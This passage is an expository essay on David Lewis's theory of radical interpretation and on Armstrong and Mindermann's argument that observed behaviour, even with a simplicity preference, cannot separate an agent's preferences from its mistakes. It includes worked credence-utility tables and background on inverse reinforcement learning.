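# David Lewis's radical interpretation and why behaviour does not fix an agent's preferences

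## Lewis's problem and his six constraints

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, desires and means from facts stated without reference to any of those things. Donald Davidson named the problem, building on a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. O. Quine about a translator who meets an unknown language. In 1974 David Lewis (1941–2001) recast it as a question about how physical facts settle mental ones, and he listed six constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. A related problem came up in AI research in 2018, when Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued, without citing Lewis, that even with complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, one cannot distinguish what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes.

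Even a small case shows the difficulty. Suppose that Karl, as Lewis calls the person being interpreted, spoons white powder from an unmarked jar into his coffee, and the powder is salt. He may have wanted sugar and mistaken the salt for it, or he may like salt in his coffee and have made no mistake.

Both readings make good sense of the act, and a little arithmetic shows how good. Beliefs and desires come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and a utility is a degree of desire, expressed as a number. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Here are two interpretations of Karl, that is, two assignments of beliefs and desires to him:

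| | Credence that the jar holds sugar | Utility of sweet coffee | Utility of plain coffee | Utility of salty coffee | Expected utility of adding the powder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl wants sugar | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Karl wants salt | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Leaving the coffee plain is worth 4 on either reading, so adding the powder is the better act on both, by the same margin. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the comparison changes from 9 against 4 to 37 against 17, and adding the powder is still better.

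Decision theorists can measure utilities from choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam lowest and one in Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. But this calculation takes the chances as given. Karl's credences are as unknown as his utilities, so an error about one can mask an error about the other.

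### The problem

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, divides what there is to know about Karl into four parts:

- P is the whole truth about Karl as a physical system: his movements, the light and sound that reach him, the same facts about every part of him down to the charges of his particles, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among all of these.
- Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as the interpreters would express them in their own language (the "o" stands for "our").
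- Ak is the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them in his.
- M is what Karl's sentences mean, chiefly the conditions under which they are true, along with a grammar that generates those conditions from the parts of the sentences.

The problem is to start from P and solve for the other three. Ao and Ak are connected only by M. They are separate unknowns because whether Karl believes that snow is white is a different question from whether "ownsnay isyay itewhay" is a sentence he could use to express something he believes.

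P includes much more than a record of what Karl does. It also covers the physical state of his brain and what he would have done if someone had put a label on the jar. This matters for any comparison with the 2018 result, which concerns behaviour.

Lewis asks how, and how far, the physical facts determine the mental facts, not how anyone could find out about Karl. He introduces a "mighty knower", who starts with all of P and works out everything else from it, only to dramatize this question. Real investigators have partial data and poor memories, but Lewis treats those limits as irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* places him with Quine and against Davidson on this point, because Lewis is asking what P can fix at all.

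The question presupposes what Lewis calls a minimal materialism, the view that two Karls exactly alike with respect to P could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. It is minimal partly because P may include the physics of astral bodies, if there are any, and partly because it does not require that anyone could state the mental facts P determines in the language of physics. It also leaves room for indeterminacy. If P allows two equally correct answers for one Karl, it allows the same two for his duplicate, so the Karls still do not differ.

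### Where the constraints come from

P contains no rules for getting from particles to beliefs, so Lewis takes them from what he calls our general theory of persons, the common-sense principles about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another and to what a person perceives and does. He thinks this theory defines its own terms, much as a scientific theory can. Physicists introduced the word "electron" in a theory about what electrons do, and the word refers to whatever does those things. In the same way, something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles.

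The "more or less" can be made fairly exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes the device he used elsewhere: if a theory consists of three claims, and two true ones would be near enough, let its terms refer to whatever makes at least two of the three true. (In practice some claims will weigh more than others.)

The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has a system of this kind. Lewis regards this claim as so well confirmed that people take it for granted, but it could have been false.

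Everybody has the concepts of belief and desire, so Lewis concludes that everybody must share the theory behind them. He excludes specialist findings from this theory because including them would change the subject. He would like to call its principles analytic, or roughly, true by definition. He doesn't, because it is doubtful whether meanings are determinate enough for there to be such truths, and that doubt is part of the problem he is discussing. He adds that his six principles overlap and that he may well have missed important ones.

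### Charity

The Principle of Charity says that interpreters should represent Karl as having the beliefs and desires he ought to have. The interpreters will take these to be roughly the beliefs and desires they have themselves, or would have in his place.

A crude version of Charity would give Karl the interpreters' own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis thinks this uncharitable. Karl has lived a different life, and interpreters should not credit him with beliefs he has had no reason to form. They should even credit him with errors they would have made on his evidence. If the unmarked jar held sugar every morning for twenty years and somebody refilled it with salt last night, Charity favours the reading on which Karl falsely believes he is adding sugar. This is one difference between Lewis and Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis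 wants as many of a person's beliefs as possible to come out rational, and a rational belief can be false.

His improved version has two halves. There must exist a common inductive method, I, that leads from evidence to belief, and a common system of basic intrinsic values, V, that leads from belief to desire, such that approximately:

- I takes the interpreters' life history of evidence to the interpreters' beliefs, and takes Karl's life history of evidence to Karl's beliefs;
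- V takes the interpreters' beliefs to the interpreters' desires, and takes Karl's beliefs to Karl's desires.

So Karl's particular beliefs and desires can differ a good deal from his interpreters', even though he shares their way of learning and their basic values. Lewis insists that they share these only "approximately", because upbringing may alter both. A person may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, for example, or to like raw eel. Common sense includes no precise account of how upbringing has these effects, so Lewis leaves them out as an idealization and advises against applying the principle too strictly.

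An obvious complaint is that all this forces the interpreters' opinions on Karl. Lewis accepts the description and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This seems right as a reply about standards, since anyone who judges what Karl ought to believe must use their own judgement. It is a weaker reply to someone who doubts that Karl resembles his interpreters. Adrian Piper raises this doubt in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She finds it far from obvious that Charity holds even between neighbouring voting districts, and thinks it fits mainly small, insulated communities. Lewis could answer that neighbours who vote differently may still share basic values and differ in what they have seen and been told. How much of the difference this explains is an open question, and he doesn't specify how close the match must be.

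The wording also leaves open what counts as an inductive method. Because Karl's life history differs from his interpreters', some function will always take their evidence to their beliefs and his evidence to any beliefs one likes, however mad. If any such function counted as an inductive method, the half of the principle that concerns beliefs would exclude nothing. Lewis plainly has in mind methods that a sensible person could follow and values of a recognizable sort, but in 1974 he does not say what makes a method sensible or a value recognizable. His later work takes up the question.

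### Rationalization

Whereas Charity works from the evidence that has reached Karl, the Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to him give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up at noon, an interpreter should ascribe attitudes according to which it was good for his arm to go up then.

Lewis then restates this principle using expected utility. He considers a suitable set of propositions about how Karl might behave at a given time, exactly one of which must come true. The one that comes true should be "the one (or: one of the ones)" with maximum expected utility, given all the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl at that time. Those attitudes must be coherent enough for the comparison to make sense. Lewis argues that decision theory does not fall under his ban on specialist science because, without its frills, it is a systematic statement of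 platitudes about belief, desire and choice. "Behaviour" here means raw bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers tracing a certain path. Describing him as signing a cheque is already partly interpretation, though Lewis is willing to restate the principle for people who prefer this richer sense of "behaviour".

Rationalization alone excludes very little. Both rows of the table on coffee satisfy it. The clause "one of the ones", which is there to allow for ties, also admits total indifference. If we assign Karl the same utility for every outcome, all his possible acts tie for the maximum, so the condition holds no matter what he does. The informal version excludes this case, because someone who is totally indifferent has no good reason to raise an arm.

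In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, Elliott discusses another case, due to Robert Williams. An "option-fatalist" is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is the thing she in fact does. Since that option has no competitors, Rationalization can never rule this reading out. Elliott replies that a person who started from reasonable beliefs and updated them sensibly on a normal life of experience would not end up a fatalist of this kind. Charity therefore excludes the reading, as it does the flat utilities, which are nothing like the values Lewis expects interpreters and Karl to share.

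Critics have sometimes supposed that Lewis relied on theorems in decision theory showing that preferences that meet certain conditions fix a unique pair of credences and utilities. Elliott argues that Lewis neither needed nor claimed such uniqueness. Uniqueness usually requires unrealistic idealizations, and without them one set of preferences may fit several pairs. Elliott also rejects the common reading of Lewis on which the best interpretation is the one that makes Karl most rational.

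### The constraints that involve language

The Principle of Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with his meanings. Lewis had argued in earlier work that a population speaks a language by maintaining a convention of truthfulness in it, and Karl's attitudes should include his share of that convention. Suppose M makes "Ionlay!" true when a lion is present. Then Karl should want not to utter it unless a lion is present, and should believe that one is present when he hears it. He should also believe that his conversational partners have a similar desire and respond to the word as he does, and that they expect all this of him, or at least do not expect otherwise.

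Generativity applies only to M. An interpreter should be able to specify the truth conditions of Karl's sentences in finite terms, preferably by fairly uniform and simple rules. Under the Manifestation Principle, Karl's beliefs as expressed in his own language should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deceit or secrecy. Lewis suspects that desires need a similar principle but does not see how to state it. The Triangle Principle requires the degree of Karl's belief or desire to be the same whether it is reported with a sentence of his language or with a sentence of the interpreters' language that has the same truth condition.

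### Language first or attitudes first

Lewis sketches three ways to apply the constraints. Method 1 takes as much as possible from Davidson, who starts with the sentences Karl holds true and asks what Karl believes and what the sentences mean. The interpreter uses Charity to fill in Ao provisionally, infers Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's language from his dispositions to speak, and then adjusts meanings and beliefs together until Charity, Generativity and the Triangle Principle are in reasonable balance. The interpreter adds desires only after that, using Rationalization. If the revised attitudes would have changed the earlier steps, the interpreter repeats the process.

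Lewis doubts that this is adequate. It does not use Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization to constrain Karl's desires but not his beliefs. He suspects that Davidson's part of the problem might be badly indeterminate by itself even if the whole problem is not.

Method 2, which he favours, nearly reverses this order. The interpreter first works out all of Ao from P, using Rationalization and Charity and treating speech like any other behaviour. The interpreter then uses the attitudes about speech to determine M, through Truthfulness and Generativity, and derives Ak by the Triangle Principle. Manifestation should be satisfied without further work.

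In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker regularly applies "blue" to emeralds. Either she means green by "blue" and her belief about emeralds is true, or she means blue and her belief is false. Davidson holds that nothing in the world decides between the two. Lewis does not discuss the case, but on Method 2 an interpreter would begin with what the speaker has seen and how she sorts, matches and looks for coloured things when nobody is talking. If this evidence settles what she believes about emeralds, it also settles what she means by "blue".

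Method 3 is to solve for Ao, Ak and M together by trying every combination and keeping those that fit best. Lewis would not much mind falling back on it, because he was not looking for a practical procedure and the mighty knower has unlimited patience.

### The indeterminacy that Lewis refuses

Lewis accepts that P may leave some things open. The truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle how to parse them or what their parts mean, so two grammars can agree on when every sentence is true but disagree about whether a word applies to rabbits or to brief time-slices of rabbits. He also accepts an indeterminacy of compromise, which arises because sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint and there are several ways to trade them off. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

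Lewis does not accept that two interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly and yet differ about what Karl believes, what he desires or when his sentences are true. He says that he has seen no convincing example of this and that no proof could persuade him of it. If someone proved that the known constraints permit two perfect solutions, Lewis would conclude that a constraint is still missing.

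Elliott observes that Lewis offers no proof of uniqueness, and Lewis could answer any counterexample by saying that a constraint is missing. But the list of six can still be refuted. One pair of perfect but conflicting interpretations would show that it is incomplete, as Lewis himself says beforehand. He also can't add a rule just to get rid of one awkward interpretation, because any new constraint has to belong to common sense. Elliott quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis says that ordinary people should be able to recognize such a principle, once someone has explained it, as something they believed all along.

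Piper makes a different charge of emptiness, arguing that on one reading of Lewis's theory, any behaviour trivially confirms both Charity and Rationalization. The case of the option-fatalist shows that this charge is fair against Rationalization alone. It is much less convincing against the two constraints together, because Lewis's own example of the thief describes a person whose behaviour fits no interpretation perfectly.

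The weaker point is that Lewis gives no way to tell when the list is complete. Suppose a critic produced two perfect interpretations, and years of searching turned up no platitude that separated them. Lewis could still say that one must exist. He calls this position a "Credo", which seems the right word. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) does allow that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate, but he does not say whether the tied schemes could be perfect.

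## How Lewis revised the theory

Lewis wrote those postscripts for a reprint of the 1974 paper in *Philosophical Papers* (1983). In the first, he calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic". He had asked which beliefs and desires best fit the physical facts about Karl, as if Karl were the only creature of his kind. Lewis now argues that if Karl is human, interpreters should first work out what the inner states of human beings amount to in general, and then ask which of those states Karl is in.

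### Interpreting Karl by his kind

Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In these machines, a hardware state S counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the causal role S plays in how a 58C works. Suppose one 58C has a manufacturing defect. It can still get into S, but S has different causes and effects in this machine, and someone who studied it alone would have no reason to connect S with that number. Lewis thinks that when the defective machine is in S, it still has the number in register 17, because that is what S is in a 58C.

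Karl might likewise believe himself a fool, or desire fame, because he is in a state that plays the right role in most people, even though nobody would ascribe those attitudes to him from the facts about him alone. Interpreters therefore need a scheme, which is a rule that assigns beliefs and desires to each total physical state that members of Karl's kind can be in. The best scheme is the one that best satisfies the constraints overall, across different people and times, including how these people might have been. Karl has whatever attitudes that scheme assigns to his present state, even if it satisfies the constraints poorly in his own case.

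Elliott quotes a 1991 letter in which Lewis also calls the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic", and treats this as another aspect of the same complaint. In *Reduction of Mind*, his 1994 survey of his own views, Lewis insists that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. While a behaviourist looks for the attitudes that make best sense of what a person is disposed to do, Lewis looks for those that make best sense of what an inner state tends to cause in general. His view therefore allows for an incurable paralytic with a rich mental life, and for a resolute deceiver who would hide his real attitudes whatever happened. It also means that two people could have the same dispositions to behave and still want different things, because they are in different inner states.

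The drawback is that Karl's attitudes depend partly on other people. Lewis is sympathetic to the opposite intuition, that what Karl believes is a fact about Karl alone, and he offers a compromise. The state is entirely inside Karl, but it counts as a belief that he is a fool partly because of its role in other people. Exceptions like the faulty calculator must also remain rare.

Lewis is less definite about what Karl's kind is. It could be all human beings or some narrower group. If the choice makes a difference and nothing settles it, he accepts that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate. He even allows that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl and the ways Karl might have been, in which case the correction would change very little.

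### The principle of fit

In another 1983 paper, Lewis sorts the constraints on attitudes into two groups. Principles of fit require the content of a mental state to match its typical causes and effects. For example, an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Principles of humanity favour some contents over others, whatever their causes and effects. Lewis applies the principles of fit first, then uses the principles of humanity to choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

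Lewis makes fit precise for a simplified agent, and Elliott reconstructs the details. Let a possible world be a complete way that things could be. A credence function P gives each world a probability, and a utility function U gives each world a number for how much Karl wants things to be that way. (From here on, P means this function and not the physical facts about Karl.) When Karl receives evidence e, his credences become P(·|e): the worlds that conflict with e drop to zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1. After e, the expected utility of behaving in way b is

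EU(b | e) = Σ P(w | e and b) × U(w), summed over all worlds w.

A probability function P and a utility function U fit Karl if and only if, for every course of evidence e, receiving e would put him in a state that causes behaviour with the highest expected utility, as calculated from P(·|e) and U.

The words "for every course of evidence" are a change from 1974. In Lewis's wording then, Charity concerned the evidence Karl has actually received and Rationalization concerned what he actually does. Neither principle, taken separately, covers what he would have done on evidence he never gets. Elliott gives the example of a fear of clowns, which Karl may have because the sight of a red nose and silly shoes would make him run, even if he never sees a clown.

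### Why fit is not enough

This is a demanding test, and yet wildly different interpretations can pass it together. Suppose that somebody offers Karl a cup and he reaches for it. On the ordinary reading he is fairly sure that it holds coffee, and he likes coffee. A perverse reading swaps coffee and mud in both his credences and his utilities:

| | Credence that it is coffee | Credence that it is mud | Utility of coffee | Utility of mud | Utility of refusing | Expected utility of drinking |
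|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Perverse reading | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Drinking beats refusing by 0.9 to 0.5 on both readings, so Karl's reaching for the cup cannot tell them apart.

His first sip might. If the stuff tastes of mud, Karl will put the cup down, whereas someone who loved mud would carry on drinking. Since fit covers behaviour on all possible evidence, this simple swap fails. A more careful one succeeds. It exchanges coffee and mud only between worlds in which Karl has the same experiences:

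| What the cup holds | What it tastes of | Ordinary credence | Ordinary utility | Perverse credence | Perverse utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mud | Coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Coffee | Mud | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mud | Mud | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Perverse Karl behaves exactly as ordinary Karl does, but he wants mud and is fairly sure that the cup contains mud that tastes like coffee. If he tastes coffee, he concludes that it is mud and keeps drinking. If he tastes mud, he concludes that it is coffee and puts the cup down.

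The general argument starts with any permutation σ of the possible worlds that sends each world to one in which Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. We can then define a new interpretation by P′(w) = P(σ(w)) and U′(w) = U(σ(w)). Suppose A is a proposition that concerns only Karl's evidence and behaviour. Since σ shuffles the worlds in A among themselves, the total credence in A stays the same, and so does the sum of credence times utility over A. The expected utility of A is the second divided by the first, so it stays the same too. This holds when A is "e and b", the proposition that Karl has evidence e and behaves in way b, so both interpretations give the same expected utility to every way of behaving on every course of evidence. So if P and U fit Karl, P′ and U′ fit him equally well.

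Lewis's own argument is essentially the same, but its result is slightly more general. He groups worlds that are alike in Karl's evidence and behaviour, and notes that fit depends only on each group's total credence and average utility. Interpreters can therefore shift credence or utility within a group without changing the fit. They can move credence towards worlds in which everything Karl hasn't observed breaks the patterns in what he has observed, or move utility towards worlds in which everything he hasn't observed is horribly nasty. Lewis admits that his simplifications are "dire", since he ignores intentions, changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, among other things. He conjectures that the conclusion would still hold without these simplifications.

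Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, describes a change to credences and utilities that is more than a permutation. Three worlds in one group have credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 6 and 9, so their credence-weighted average utility is 7. The average is still 7 if the credences become 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and the utilities become 7, 7 and 5. Interpreters might detect this change if beliefs and desires are separate brain states that can occur in new combinations, because the new credences with the old utilities average only 4.5. But they could not detect a permutation this way, because they can apply it to every belief state and every desire state at once.

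Elliott also considers whether changing values could help. If Karl's basic values shifted in a regular way with his beliefs, two interpretations that agreed about his choices today might disagree about his choices next year. Elliott doubts that people's values change regularly enough to remove the problem, and this doubt seems right.

### The principles of humanity

Lewis's remedy is to restrict what Karl can believe and want. In *Reduction of Mind*, he mentions three kinds of limit. Some basic desires are unintelligible, such as a craving for a saucer of mud with no further reason behind it. Some hypotheses are implausible before any evidence comes in. Some contents are too gerrymandered for anyone to believe or desire them without special reason.

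The first two limits rule out the perverse interpretation of Karl and the cup, because it gives him an unintelligible desire and has him start life far too ready to believe in mud that tastes like coffee. The third limit favours desires whose content is more natural. A natural property, in Lewis's sense, is one whose instances really resemble one another, and naturalness comes in degrees. This limit doesn't help with the cup, because mud is about as natural a category as coffee. It applies to cases like one that Elliott quotes from Lewis, a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday, this desire would lead him to act just as the ordinary desire for a long life would, unless he came to doubt his date of birth. Lewis prefers the ordinary desire because its content is more natural.

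Lewis also used naturalness to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any consistent theory can be made true in countless ways if we can freely reassign what its words refer to. Lewis replied that the words must refer to reasonably natural things. Putnam objected that this rule would be just more theory, and equally open to reinterpretation. But a correct interpretation only has to conform to the rule; the people being interpreted don't have to believe it or even state it. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this reply wholly persuasive, but doubts that the solution carries over from language to thought, because Lewis refuses to assume that thoughts are built like sentences. The doubt has some force, because a credence function over worlds contains no predicates that could refer to more or less natural properties, and Lewis doesn't explain how to measure its naturalness.

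Elliott quotes a few passages from Lewis on the principles of humanity and says they are more or less all that Lewis wrote on the subject. Lewis also gave little argument that the principles would rule out enough of the possible interpretations.

The limits can also conflict. Suppose Otto really craves mud, and finishes a cup of something that looks, smells and tastes like mud. Under the permuted interpretation, he wants coffee and believes he has found some that tastes of mud. The original interpretation gives him an unintelligible desire, while the permuted one gives him a ridiculous belief. Lewis calls these limits presumptions, so a correct interpretation could violate either one, but he doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. Interpretation by kind may help, but only if Otto shares the relevant brain state with people whose desires are easier to identify.

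### The dispute over representation theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a different objection in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021). They argue that the interpreters can't start with Charity, because applying it requires knowing the content of Karl's evidence and what he thought before he had any, and both are already facts about his mind. That leaves Rationalization, which starts from raw behaviour. In their view Lewis therefore needs a representation theorem, which derives credences and utilities from preferences.

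They argue that every available theorem fails him in at least one of three ways:

- It leaves too much open. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis drew on, preferences fix only the product of probability and utility (with the utility of a tautology set at 0). A credence of 0.4 with a utility of 1 gives the same product as a credence of 0.8 with a utility of 0.5.
- It demands too much. Leonard Savage's theorem does yield unique credences, but it requires preferences among acts whose outcome is the same whatever happens. Even a weakened version requires an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.
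- It uses facts that interpreters can't get from physics. Richard Bradley's theorem needs preferences between conditionals such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer", and no choice that anyone could offer Karl would reveal them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who call the agent Karla rather than Karl, illustrate the first failure with two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and Karl will have a successful career. The other is that it will snow in Copenhagen and he will have a successful career. Karl may well think the second more likely, but they argue that his preferences don't determine which he thinks more likely. They add that naturalness can't settle it, since neither credence function is more natural than the other. However, the example works only if Karl values the two prospects differently. If he values them equally, all the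 alternatives that Jeffrey's theorem permits keep the two credences in the same order.

Elliott denies in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that Lewis needed such a theorem, partly because common sense gives no reason to impose its unrealistic conditions on Karl. The theorems also require the wrong information, since they rely on what Karl would choose if he had different options, while Lewis asks what Karl would do if he had different evidence.

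These questions can have different answers. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. He prefers changing lanes to continuing and letting the other rider go round him, and he prefers continuing to stopping. If he found he couldn't change lanes, he might infer that the other rider couldn't either, and stop. So the choice he would make if he couldn't change lanes would not reveal his current preference for continuing over stopping.

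Elliott answers the objection that facts about evidence and choice are already mental by arguing that Lewis solves for all the mental facts together. For example, a state that round things typically cause is a poor candidate for the experience of seeing something round if it doesn't also lead to the usual beliefs and behaviour. What Karl takes his options to be is another unknown in the same problem. This is no more viciously circular than solving several equations at once.

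Elliott seems to be right about what Lewis needed, but too many interpretations may still fit. Elliott himself argues in his 2021 paper that this problem is worse than Lewis showed. What Karl would do given different evidence reveals at most his favourite option each time, and little about how he ranks the rest. Whether the interpretations can be narrowed down further then depends on the principles of humanity. These work quite well in the snow example, because a person with reasonable starting beliefs and some knowledge of the weather will think snow likelier in one city than in the other. They won't fix his credence to two decimal places, but Lewis thought it unrealistic to attribute such exact credences to people. The more serious problem is that nobody has written the principles out, so nobody can check how many interpretations satisfy them.

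### Near-enough rationality

The principle of fit describes an agent who always maximises expected utility, but Lewis did not believe that people always do this. In *Reduction of Mind*, he says that, according to common sense, people have "imperfect, near-enough rationality". As everybody knows, they overlook options, commit fallacies and engage in doublethink.

Elliott therefore rejects the reading on which the correct interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. On that reading, an interpreter could never make Karl out to be too rational, yet Lewis warned interpreters against doing so. The best interpretation is the one that best fits common-sense expectations about people, which include some error. Karl can therefore be irrational in two ways. His states may fail to play their normal roles, as in the faulty calculator, or they may play those roles and still leave him somewhat irrational,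 because the roles require only moderate good sense.

Approximate rationality is a much more believable assumption than ideal rationality, but it makes the problem of fit harder. Each departure from perfect maximisation that interpreters tolerate allows more interpretations, and Lewis does not specify how close to perfect an agent must be. Suppose Karl drinks a strong coffee at midnight and then lies awake until four. He may have wanted the coffee more than the sleep, or he may have wanted the sleep more and made a mistake. Both desires are intelligible, neither reading requires strange prior beliefs, and coffee and sleep are natural things to want. Further facts about Karl's brain, and about people in similar states, might decide between the readings, but we cannot tell from Lewis's stated principles which facts those would be.

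## Why simplicity does not separate wants from mistakes

Karl's midnight coffee is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) treat this problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation and has to separate its wants from its mistakes.

### Learning what an agent wants

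In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This suits chess, because a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. A reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from an agent's optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large-scale use of this method, in which a model of travellers' route preferences, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

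Rawat and Rust describe the whole field, along with its older counterpart in economics, as assuming that people choose rationally. Many researchers assume only noisy rationality, which means that an agent may choose any action but is more likely to choose better ones. This allows for random slips but not for somebody who makes the same mistake every evening, because an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that this person wants the result.

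Armstrong and Mindermann make no assumption about how rational the agent is. They describe it with two unknowns, a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner p, which is unrelated to the P of earlier sections, contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if they produce the observed policy π, that is, if p(R) = π.

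The observer knows all of π, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Asking it what it wants can't help either, because its answer is one more action that π already covers. But the observer knows less than Lewis's mighty knower, who also knows the facts about the agent's brain.

### Two older ambiguities

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fix a reward function, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two causes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One, which they call representational unidentifiability, covers two points familiar from Karl's utilities: rewards have no fixed zero or unit, and a constant reward function makes every policy optimal.

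Their other cause, experimental unidentifiability, is that the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. If we add a bonus for entering the kitchen and an equal penalty for leaving it (adjusted if the agent discounts future rewards), the two cancel out and the best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that, in a single environment, expert behaviour fixes the reward function only up to changes of this kind, however much data the observer has. But the cancellation depends on how likely each action is to lead to the kitchen, and it fails in an environment where those probabilities differ enough.

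Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove this ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their method selects the most informative environments and needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. It assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and its guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that.

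The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Observing the agent in new environments may not remove it, because some combination of wants and mistakes will explain whatever the agent does there.

### Any reward function fits any policy

Their Theorem 1 shows that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also includes a converse, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function.

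Here is a small example. An agent picks salad when it is calm and cake when it is tired. At least five readings fit:

- A: it always wants salad, and it errs when tired.
- B: it wants exactly what it picks.
- C: it wants nothing.
- D: it wants the reverse of every pick, and it always fails.
- E: it always wants cake, and it errs when calm.

All five predict the same behaviour, but they give different advice to a helper who will serve the agent one meal when it is calm and one when it is tired. Suppose that reading A is true, so that each salad is worth 1 and each cake 0:

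| Reading | Reward function | Planner | What the helper serves (calm, tired) | Score by reading A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for salad, 0 for cake | Best option when calm, worst when tired | Salad, salad | 2 |
| B | 1 for whatever the agent picks, 0 for the alternative | Always the best option | Salad, cake | 1 |
| C | 0 for everything | Follows the policy regardless of reward | Anything | 0 to 2 |
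| D | −1 for whatever the agent picks, 0 for the alternative | Always the worst option | Cake, salad | 1 |
| E | −1 for salad, 0 for cake | Worst option when calm, best when tired | Cake, cake | 0 |

A helper who acts on B copies the agent's behaviour, mistakes included, while one who acts on E gives the agent the opposite of what it wants at every meal.

Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Under reading A, a helper who serves n salads has a regret of 2 − n. Under reading E, where each cake is worth 1 more than each salad, the same helper has a regret of n. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Since the worst possible regret is 2, no helper can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. A helper who tosses a coin before each meal has an average regret of exactly half the maximum.

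*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version for a machine that receives only a distorted signal of its true reward and has no information about the distortion. Under the reward function with the largest gap between the most reward any policy can collect, M, and the least, m, a policy that collects G has a regret of M − G. If we turn the rewards upside down, so that the best outcomes become the worst, the same policy has a regret of G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that gap. Some distortion gives the machine the same signal in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

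Armstrong and Mindermann carry this over to their own problem by treating the observed policy as a distorted signal of what the agent wants. The result concerns the worst case, so it limits what a helper can guarantee but doesn't show how badly a typical helper will do. To judge what is likely, the observer must first say how probable each planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

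Behaviour can't supply the P(p) in this formula. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods that use behaviour alone rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

### Measuring simplicity

Theorem 1 is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method succeeds if it has to treat every possibility alike. Preferring simpler possibilities usually solves this problem, so an obvious remedy is to treat simpler pairs as more probable.

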